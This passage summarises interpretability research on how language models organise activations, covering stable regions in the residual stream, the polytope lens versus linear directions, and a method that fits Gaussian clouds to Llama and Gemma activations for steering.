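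Language models may have meaningful regions that are much larger than polytopes. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved in 50 steps from one prompt's activations after a model's first layer to another's. For prompts with different continuations, the model's final activations hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. For similar prompts, such as the same sentence ending in "mist" or "dust", the final activations changed gradually.

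In Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, hundreds or thousands of gates (smooth counterparts of on/off neurons) changed sign along paths that seemed to cross only one of these larger boundaries. The pattern was absent in models with random weights and became sharper with training and model size. Unlike polytopes, these stable regions therefore result from training. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma. Their evidence for the size of the regions is indirect.

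The polytope lens has not replaced the view that models represent concepts as directions. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives linear directions and low-dimensional manifolds (smooth, possibly curved sets) as examples of how models encode concepts. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) keeps the idea that meaning depends on location, and cites the polytope lens as a source for its practice of interpreting units separately for each input.

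*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) combines regions with directions. It fits between 1,000 and 32,000 overlapping Gaussian clouds to 100 million activations from each of several layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Each cloud has a centre and ten directions of variation, so the method describes an activation by its cloud and its position within that cloud. One cloud in Llama covers film genres, and another covers uses of the word "National".

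In most tests, moving activations towards a cloud's centre steered the model's output better than sparse autoencoders did, a standard method for finding meaningful directions. The clouds are fitted statistically to activations rather than defined by the boundaries of neurons. Like polytopes, they often have to be grouped, because a broad concept such as emotion spans several neighbouring clouds.
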